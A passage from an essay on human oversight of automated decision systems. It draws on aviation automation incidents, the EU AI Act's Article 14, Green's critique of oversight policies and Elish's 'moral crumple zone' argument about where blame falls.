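The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the tail motor, continued by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. Their maintenance entry reported the faulty speed and altitude readings but not the shaking control column or the switch they had used. The mechanics and the next crew therefore had an incomplete warning, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

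Most recoveries leave even less of a record, because nobody opens a major investigation into an uneventful landing. Qantas flight 72 is an exception because people were hurt. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, reports that the flight control computers responded by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. According to FlightGlobal, the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, and a milder one followed nearly three minutes later.

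The pilots judged that it might happen again, so they diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. They could not have prevented the injuries, and they cannot be credited with saving the aircraft from that dive, because the computers' first command ended by itself. But they had to decide how to respond to a failure that the designers had not foreseen.

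The Qantas case makes the design of Air France 447 look more reasonable. The Qantas computers acted on false readings, while those on Air France 447 rejected inconsistent readings and handed control to pilots who then made fatal mistakes. Handing over sooner would not have solved both problems, because computers that hand over too readily leave unprepared pilots in control more often.

Airbus could correct the Qantas fault permanently. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that this was the only known case of the fault in over 28 million flight hours, and that Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent a repeat. Retraining could not remove a human error from every crew so completely. But Airbus redesigned the algorithm only after the failure, and the investigators never established what had triggered the false readings.

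The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a US group from the regulator and the industry, studied how crews manage an aircraft's flight path, using data from accidents, incidents and normal flights. Cockpit observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on about one in five normal flights, and the crews nearly always dealt with it. The group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to take over.

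At that rate, crews would handle about 200,000 malfunctions in a million flights. Most are minor, and nobody knows how many would cause an accident without a pilot. If only one in 10,000 would, pilots would be preventing 20 accidents per million flights, compared with the roughly one to three accidents of any severity that airliners have. The one in 10,000 is invented, and an aircraft designed to fly without pilots would handle some of these malfunctions itself. But figures that attribute accidents to pilots don't count any of the malfunctions that crews handled safely.

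### Why people stay even where they add errors

Even when reviewers add more errors than they remove, organisations may have reasons to keep them.

Accountability is one reason to keep people involved. A defendant whom a judge detains can ask for reasons and appeal, and voters or a senior court can hold the judge to account, whereas punishing a risk score would serve no purpose. But accountability does not require a person to approve every output. The official who bought the algorithm and the company that built it can also answer for its errors, and they often had more influence over those errors than the person approving the outputs.

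People also disagree about what the right decision would be. How many defendants a court should jail to prevent one violent crime depends on how one weighs liberty against safety, so an accuracy score cannot settle it. A judge can weigh them case by case, but two judges may then treat similar defendants differently. The public could instead debate what level of risk justifies jail, and courts could apply that threshold to everyone. This would make the choice more consistent and easier to challenge, but it would leave out circumstances the algorithm does not record.

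I think the best safety reason for keeping a person involved is that a person can sometimes improvise a response to a failure the designers did not imagine and so could not program for. But a company that keeps a person for emergencies has to provide the information, time, training and authority to act. The lookouts on the *Royal Majesty* saw that something was unusual but had no authority to change course, and the pilots of flight 447 had too little time and practice to respond well. Meeting these requirements may cost much of what the company hoped to save by automating.

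### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces the article's text.

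The article requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 14 names the bias, which improves on rules that only require a person to approve each decision. But the Pakistani trial of doctors trained in AI suggests that awareness of the bias does little to prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum correction rate and no maximum harmful override rate. A developer could provide an override button and a warning about bias without knowing whether overseers use either well.

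The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Checking separately helps, but the same blurred image may mislead both people. If each would wrongly accept 10% of false matches, two independent checks would let through 1%. If the second check had "high" dependence on the first, as defined in Swain and Guttmann's equations, they would let through 5.5%.

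None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. Leaseurope, a European leasing federation, explains that they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

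### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed about 40 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the presence of a person therefore reassures the public without correcting the algorithm, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

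Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. It would then have to let the public review and approve the plan. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers often have many cases to review and little time.

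His first claim is too broad if it means that people can never oversee algorithms. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, probably because they had other information, which many overseers under these policies may lack. A defender of Article 14 could also reply that institutional review happens before an algorithm is used, and that once it is in use, the person on the case may be the only one able to stop a wrong decision.

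The two forms of oversight are compatible, and Green's requirement for evidence would improve both. An agency could test its reviewers on past cases with known outcomes and measure how many errors they correct and how many they add. If they add more than they correct, it could give them better information, limit them to certain cases or stop using the algorithm. The agency would need to repeat the test, because the reviewers' habits and the algorithm may change. Its assessors can also make mistakes, but they have more time than a reviewer with a queue of cases.

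### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking moral and legal responsibility even though they had limited control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its summary of the idea that the blame can fall on the operator by accident or by intention.

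The legal outcome in Tempe fits her argument fairly well. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had designed the braking rules, switched off Volvo's system and failed to guard against complacency.

But responsibility does not always fall on the operator. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Official investigators also examined causes well beyond the operators' actions in each of these accidents, so Elish's argument applies better to courts and news coverage than to the investigators' reports.

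The argument also does not excuse every operator. The Tempe operator could have watched the road, and the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer could have told the master that he had not seen the buoy. Both controlled those actions, even though other people had made the consequences more dangerous. Blaming them for these choices is compatible with holding the companies responsible for the design and training. Blame is unfair when an employer gives a reviewer 15 seconds per decision, no independent information and an approval target, and then treats the reviewer's signature as proof that the decision was theirs.
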